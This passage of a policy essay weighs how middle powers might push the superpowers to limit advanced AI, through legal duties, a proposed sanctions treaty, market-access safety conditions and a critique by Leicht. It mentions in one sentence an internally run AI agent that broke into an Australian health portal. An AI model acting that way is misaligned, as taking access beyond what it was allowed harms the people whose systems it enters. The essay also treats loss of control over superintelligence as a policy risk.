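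The legal argument about cross-border harm relies on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024, when it rejected a climate complaint by six young Portuguese people against 32 other countries. A Kenyan would also struggle to find a court to hear a case against China or the United States. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain under it.

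Even if the duty exists, it does not determine how strict the limit should be. It would oblige a developer state to assess the danger, license and supervise the companies, and provide remedies for harm. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. A non-developer state could use their argument to demand that the United States regulate AI properly, but not to claim a legal right to its own preferred limit.

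### A treaty without the superpowers

States that want a limit have no court to turn to, so they would have to apply pressure themselves. Researchers at Conjecture and ControlAI propose a serious form of such pressure, a treaty among middle powers meant to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence.

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing their AI services. They would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one, rising from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose the penalties together so that no country faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, the treaty would treat dangerous research like an armed attack, and members could claim a right of self-defence. A state could escape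 the penalties by accepting inspections. The researchers suggest using the verification rules drafted by Scher and colleagues for these inspections.

The treaty would come into force once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Until then, they would risk little by signing. India and the European Union could reach both thresholds alone, with roughly 21 per cent of GDP and 23 per cent of population. Without India, the population threshold would be hard to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Australia together have only about 12 per cent of the world's people, so they would need several more countries the size of Indonesia or Nigeria. India and many other large middle-income countries have so far given priority to access to AI.

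Members would suffer losses well before they got any protection. If neither superpower joined, an Indian hospital would immediately lose American and Chinese AI services, while OpenAI kept training its models. The researchers hope that trade restrictions will make membership more attractive as the group grows, until each superpower has more to gain from joining than from racing. They also accept that timing is critical, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may put up with any embargo for a chance of total victory.

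### Conditions on market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose something much milder in an October commentary for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet agreed safety requirements, including tests before deployment and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities, report incidents to one another, and agree on red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

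Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* had already suggested in 2024 that governments make access to markets conditional on global safety standards. Political support is more recent. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the Norwegian and Finnish call by late October, up from 22 at its launch.

The countries that LaForge and Orr name produce more than a quarter of the world's output, so few companies would want to lose all of those markets. A company can keep selling there by meeting the conditions, and if testing took a month, users would keep the previous model for another month. The countries would lose much more if the company withdrew or the US government retaliated.

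A test before deployment would also give only limited protection. It would not cover an agent that a company runs only internally, like the one that broke into the Australian health portal, and it would not bind a developer that sold nothing abroad. A country that wanted to prevent dangerous models from existing would need some power over training.

### Leicht's case against outside pressure

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that nearly all such pressure will fail. The January 2026 essay predates LaForge and Orr's proposal but covers their approach. Leicht says that a rule in effect regulates development if a company has to change how it develops models in order to sell in an important market.

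His main example is the EU's AI Act. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement, and he expects any company that finds a rule too burdensome to ask the US government to intervene. He thinks this kind of regulation works best the first time, when officials can settle the details before politicians notice, as with European privacy law, but that AI now gets far too much attention for that. He expects even a Democratic administration to resist foreign rules for American companies.

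Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and governments in middle powers stop listening to advisers who ask them to use their limited influence on a global cause. He calls the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty admirably honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but considers it politically impossible because members would have no way to back down and each could gain a lot by defecting.

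He would rather middle powers focus on using AI well, protecting their economies and defending themselves against misuse. The EU cannot control what American laboratories build, but it can pay for better cyber defences. Forethought would also have middle powers use their leverage to gain access. Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly recommends a modest joint effort to preserve capacity, choice and bargaining power without opposing either superpower.

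Events since January partly support Leicht. The US government has told the Security Council that it rejects global governance of AI, and no government has turned the leaders' call into a binding rule. But the heads of several American AI companies now say they want to slow down together, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in independent evaluators. A foreign testing requirement is less likely to provoke them if they already accept the tests. Eileen Donahoe argued at the New Delhi summit that middle powers and poorer countries could influence AI safety by pooling resources and using their markets together, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Leicht's evidence is mostly about the EU acting alone, so it is less useful for judging what a larger group could do.

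Access is also less secure than it appears. Washington could withdraw it again, as it did in June, and a middle power that had given up its leverage in exchange for access would have little power to object.

Better defences would not protect anyone from losing control of superintelligence, either. Suppose a country halves its expected harm from everything except extinction. Its total expected harm falls by 40 per cent if extinction made up 20 per cent of that total, but by only 10 per cent if extinction made up 80 per cent. Leicht's advice is good for a government that mainly fears criminals and unemployment, but one that mainly fears extinction would still need somebody to limit the models.

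The two strategies overlap more than Leicht suggests. A health ministry that hires people to test models for its own protection can also have them negotiate a testing standard. Leicht nearly concedes this when he writes that middle powers with stronger AI strategies might one day influence development.

### Wanting a limit without pressing for it

A government can want a strict limit and still be right not to press for it. Suppose the rest of the world in the two-bloc example consists of 25 identical states, and a treaty would lower the limit from 2.4 to 1. Each state would gain 4.9 units. If a state lost 1 unit to American retaliation, pressing alone would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a treaty by more than 20 percentage points. Kenya could not raise the chance by that much, and Canada probably could not either.

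Joining a group is more attractive, but every member has the same reason to leave. If ten states pressed together and raised the chance by 30 percentage points, each would give up 1 unit and could expect to gain 1.5. But if one of them dropped out and the chance fell by 3 points, that state would lose only 0.15 units of expected gain and keep the 1 unit it would have given up.

A minimum membership requirement can remove that temptation. If the group acts only when all ten take part, a state that leaves gives up the full 1.5 units to save 1. The 20 per cent requirements in the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty have a similar effect on any state whose signature would bring the treaty into force. For states not needed to reach 20 per cent, the trade restrictions on outsiders are the main reason to join.

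Some kinds of support require almost no sacrifice. Malawi can vote for a limit, report incidents and promise to sign once others have, without losing access to anything. If it does none of these, the sacrifice involved in pressing for a limit doesn't explain why. Its government may not have studied the question, or it may not want the limit.

India is in a different position, because its signature could decide whether a middle-power treaty ever takes effect. It cannot excuse its silence by saying it is too small to matter. But it would give up more than most members, so it might reasonably demand guaranteed access to existing models before signing.
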